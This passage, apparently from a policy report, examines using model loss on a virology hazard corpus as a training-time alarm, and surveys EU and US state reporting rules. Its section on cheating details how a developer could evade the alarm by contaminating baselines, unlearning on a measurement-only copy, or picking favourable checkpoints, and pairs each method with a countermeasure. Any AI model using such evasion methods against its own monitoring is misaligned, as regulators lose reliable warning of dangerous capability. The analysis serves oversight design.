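| Alarm | Yes, on both the margin and the fourfold rule |
| Response | Training paused; full evaluation began on day 61 |

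The hazard loss is 0.06 nats below its expected value, and the control loss is only 0.01 nats below, so most of the unexpected progress is specific to virology. A regulator should judge the latest fall of 0.04 nats by the standard error for checkpoints measured on the same documents, because the other standard error is larger and could make the fall look like random variation.

A full report on the run would have 20 such entries, which the regulator could plot as a hazard curve and a control curve with error bars. The regulator could also convert the loss to bits per character, here 0.79, to compare it with the loss of a model that uses a different tokenizer.

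### What present rules require

None of the main rules for frontier developers mentions loss on a hazard corpus, but regulators can obtain the figures more easily under some rules than others.

| Rule | Timing | Who receives reports | Position of a hazard loss curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | European AI Office | Optional to measure, probably reportable once measured |
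| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State emergency office and the public | Reportable in summary if the developer's own framework includes it |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Office in the state's financial regulator and the public | As in California, but the regulator can add requirements |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audits from January 2028 | State emergency agency, attorney general and the public | As in California, with an outside auditor |
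| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Each company's board | Fits a promise to monitor models, with no duty to report to government |

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those that match the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. These providers must evaluate their models and reduce the risks. The Commission can now request documents and run its own evaluations of a model, so it could probably obtain a loss curve that a developer already had.

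The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, at trigger points they define by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. Measuring loss on a hazard corpus would fit that description, but a company could choose other tests.

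A signatory that measured the loss would probably have to report it. By the time a model goes on the market, the company must give the AI Office a report with "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The Code defines evaluation broadly, and a developer could hardly argue that a loss curve that had triggered a warning was irrelevant. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The inputs to a loss measurement are the documents, so this rule, read literally, would require the developer to send hazardous papers to the AI Office. The Code allows redactions in this report only where national security law requires them.

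The EU report would also arrive late. The AI Office might not learn of an alarm on day 60 of training until the model's release months later, unless the Commission asked for the loss curve first.

The three state laws share much of their text. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results when it releases a model. The developer chooses the tests, and it has a reason to leave out loss on a hazard corpus. If its framework included that loss, it would have to measure it and summarise the results, while a competitor that left it out would not.

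Large developers must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries might not cover a loss alarm halfway through pretraining, because the base model may not yet be in use. The alarm would not count as a critical safety incident either, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits those to cases involving injury, death or catastrophic harm, and to models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk.

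New York could most easily require loss curves, because its new office could do so without a new law. The office can write regulations with "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois offers a better way to check the numbers. It is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of the law, the engrossed bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted material but lets the developer forbid copying and require the auditor to read it on site. Those terms would suit a loss curve well. The enacted law also requires machine-readable summaries to make claims about models easier for others to verify,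 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, so an auditor would have little reason to examine a measurement that the developer's framework omitted.

The closest federal fit for this reporting is the voluntary White House accord that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits companies to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment, including for biosecurity and cybersecurity. An outside evaluator would check the controls, and a board committee would receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a single testing method.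 The companies have promised to meet and agree on standards, and they could adopt a common loss measurement at those meetings.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. The proposal was based on a 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department never completed the rule. The White House order of June 2026 partly restored federal review by allowing the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release, but participation is voluntary, as Newsday (2026) reports. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land (2026).

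### Trade secrets, common text and staff

Developers have good commercial reasons to keep loss curves private. A competitor who knew roughly how much compute a run had used could use the curve to work out how efficiently the developer trains. A drop near the end might show when the developer reduced the learning rate, and a change in the slope for one subject might reveal a new source of data. A competitor who saw the curve of Lu and Liu's distilled model would learn that some method could reduce the training data needed by 40% to 50%, but not which method.

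This objection is weaker when only a regulator sees the curve. Signatories to the European Commission's Code are already expected to describe scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving models, which could be more useful to a competitor than the loss on virology papers. The AI Office must treat such information as confidential. While drafting SB 53, California lawmakers moved assessments of internal use from public disclosure to confidential summaries, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. A developer could also send only the difference between the measured and expected loss, which is −0.06 in the example. The regulator would still see alarms, but could not compare companies or check the reference curve.

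Hazard losses from different companies aren't directly comparable, even in the same unit, because each company would use its own corpus. Suppose developer A reports a hazard loss of 2.19 and developer B reports 2.35. If both also measure the same public model on their own corpora and get 2.60 and 2.90, A is 0.41 nats ahead of the public model and B is 0.55 ahead. B's model looks stronger by this measure, although its raw loss is higher. Even this comparison is unreliable, since B's corpus might leave more room for improvement. Having one outside body test every model on a single corpus would remove the problem, but a leak or mistake in that corpus would affect every developer's figures.

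The regulator also needs staff who can understand the numbers. The 1% alarm margin from earlier gives about one false alarm per ordinary run if the errors are independent. If six companies each trained three large models a year using that margin, the regulator would receive about 18 false alarms a year, or one every three weeks, and its staff would have to tell contamination from progress. California sends its reports to an emergency-management office and New York to a financial regulator, and neither agency has traditionally employed people who train language models. CSIS recommends that Congress fund "durable government expertise" for evaluating frontier models.

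### How a developer could cheat

A developer could avoid an alarm by training a model on the corpus to distort the baseline for later evaluations, even though this lowers the hazard loss, which the developer would normally want to look high. If the last evaluated model had memorised 5% of the corpus, its effective compute would rise from 9.3 units to 35, as in the earlier contamination example. Under the fourfold rule, the next evaluation would then be due at about 142 units instead of 37, so the run in the example would not trigger it at 41. The margin rule would still work unless the developer had also contaminated the models used for the reference curve. A developer might also train on the corpus to impress investors or government customers with its model's expertise.

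A developer could more directly avoid the triggers by raising the hazard loss. Unlearning with RMU raised it by several nats, and the developer in the example would need an increase of only about 0.02 to avoid both triggers. It could apply the unlearning to a copy made only for the measurement. It could also raise the loss by shortening the context window or cleaning the text less thoroughly.

A third option is to choose a favourable checkpoint. If readings scatter around the true loss with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, and the errors are independent, the highest of four readings will on average be about 0.02 nats too high, almost half the alarm margin. A developer could also leave out the final checkpoints, where a lower learning rate usually reduces the loss.

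| Method of cheating | Secret corpus | Outside evaluator | Rerun on stored checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the corpus | Prevents deliberate use | Can test for memorisation and use new documents | Catches it only with new documents |
| Raising the loss on a copy | No help | Catches it if the evaluator obtains the original model | Catches it |
| Raising the loss throughout training | No help | May catch it by fine-tuning a copy or testing ability | No help, because the stored model has the same fault |
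| Changing the measurement | Catches it if the corpus holder runs the test | Catches it | Catches it with the agreed software |
| Choosing a favourable checkpoint | No help | Catches it if the evaluator sets the schedule | Catches it if the developer stored every checkpoint |

A secret corpus protects least against suppression, because a developer can suppress a whole subject using its own documents. An outside evaluator could check how quickly a copy of the model relearns virology, but nobody appears to have shown that this test can detect a rise in loss of a few hundredths of a nat. The evaluator would also have to distinguish cheating from an honest attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, since both raise the loss.

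Rerunning the loss measurements on stored checkpoints would catch the most misreporting for the least money. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so 20 checkpoints need 40 terabytes, which is trivial for a company that trains such models. The hashes would prove that the developer had not altered the files since sending the hashes, but not that the files came from the run in question. To check that, an auditor could restart training from one stored checkpoint on the recorded data and see whether the result resembled the next checkpoint. Repeating one of 20 intervals would take 5% of the run's compute, but a short part of an interval might be enough. The developer would have to protect the stored checkpoints from theft as carefully as the finished model.

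Cheating could also break the law. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A doctored loss curve would probably fall under the ban if the developer used it to show that a model was safe, but choosing a convenient checkpoint would be harder to prosecute. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with at least $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue, so deterrence would have to depend more on detection than on punishment.

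### Compute as the existing trigger

Regulators already decide which models to watch by counting training compute. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the abilities associated with systemic risk, and the three states use a threshold of 10^26. A developer can estimate compute before the run begins, which is a major advantage over loss. Counting it also requires no sensitive documents and doesn't depend on the choice of text or tokenizer.

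Compute is a weak measure because it reflects the effort put into a model, not the result. If distillation gave a large model the same advantage that Lu and Liu found in a small one, a run of 6 × 10^25 operations could match an ordinary run of about 10^26 while staying well below the states' threshold. New York's definition counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but does not expressly count the compute used to train a teacher model. Compute also doesn't reflect subject matter. A model trained on virology papers and one trained on the same number of tokens of fiction would have the same count, but the loss on a virology corpus would immediately distinguish them.

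Loss on held-out hazardous text stops being a useful measure after pretraining, whereas compute used for reinforcement learning still counts toward the total under New York's definition. A regulator that replaced its compute threshold with a loss threshold would therefore miss the stage in which a cyber agent may gain most of its skill.

The two measures are more useful together. Compute can determine which companies have to report, since they know in advance how much they plan to use, and the loss can then help determine when a model needs a closer look. This would still miss a small model trained mainly on hazardous text, because its developer would never have to report anything.

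### Mandatory reports, private reports and legal limits

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that some developers will not report voluntarily. A developer with a worrying loss curve has the most reason to keep it private, and an honest one that reports an alarm may fall behind a competitor that measures nothing. Mandatory reporting would hold them all to the same rule. It would also build up records that researchers lack, such as how often the alarm goes off in harmless runs and how long it precedes a worrying evaluation result. The measurements would cost little, although the corpus and the reference models would cost more.

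The main objection to requiring developers to report this loss is that nobody has calibrated it on hazardous knowledge. A more modest rule would require developers to store their checkpoints and submit the hashes. If researchers later found the loss informative, a regulator could compute it from the stored checkpoints, using a better corpus. This would not provide a warning during the current run, but it would preserve the evidence needed to find out whether such warnings work.

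Private sharing could start sooner. Under METR's template, a company sends an outside auditor its benchmark scores every three to six months, along with estimates of when it will cross its thresholds. Loss curves could be added to these reports, though they would need to be sent much more often to catch an alarm in a 100-day run. Keeping the curves confidential would protect training methods, avoid showing thieves which model knows the most virology, and let a developer report an ambiguous reading without causing a public scare. For evaluations in general, CSIS similarly recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods for an audit without exposing their intellectual property.

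The danger of keeping the figures confidential is that outsiders cannot tell whether anyone acts on the reports. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) raised a related concern when it urged Trump, in a letter on 9 September, to publish the voluntary framework behind the June order. It argued that the government's rules for reviewing frontier models must be public. A regulator could publish the report format, the alarm rule and the number of alarms each year while keeping the curves private. With only a few developers, even the number of alarms might identify a company, so the regulator might have to delay publishing it.

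A legal limit, such as a ban on further training once the hazard loss falls below 2.20, would be much harder to defend. If a regulator replaced the 400 documents with another 400 of the same kind, the same model's loss could easily shift by 0.03 nats in either direction. On the invented curve, a limit of 2.20 could then stop training as early as 24 units of effective compute or as late as 53, depending on which documents the regulator chose. The limit would also miss abilities gained through tools or reinforcement learning, and developers would have a strong incentive to raise the measured loss without removing the knowledge.

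Under the European Commission's Code, signatories should similarly define their risk levels by what models can do, and may add other metrics. A developer could then use the loss to decide when to test a model, but the test result would have to determine whether training or release could go ahead.
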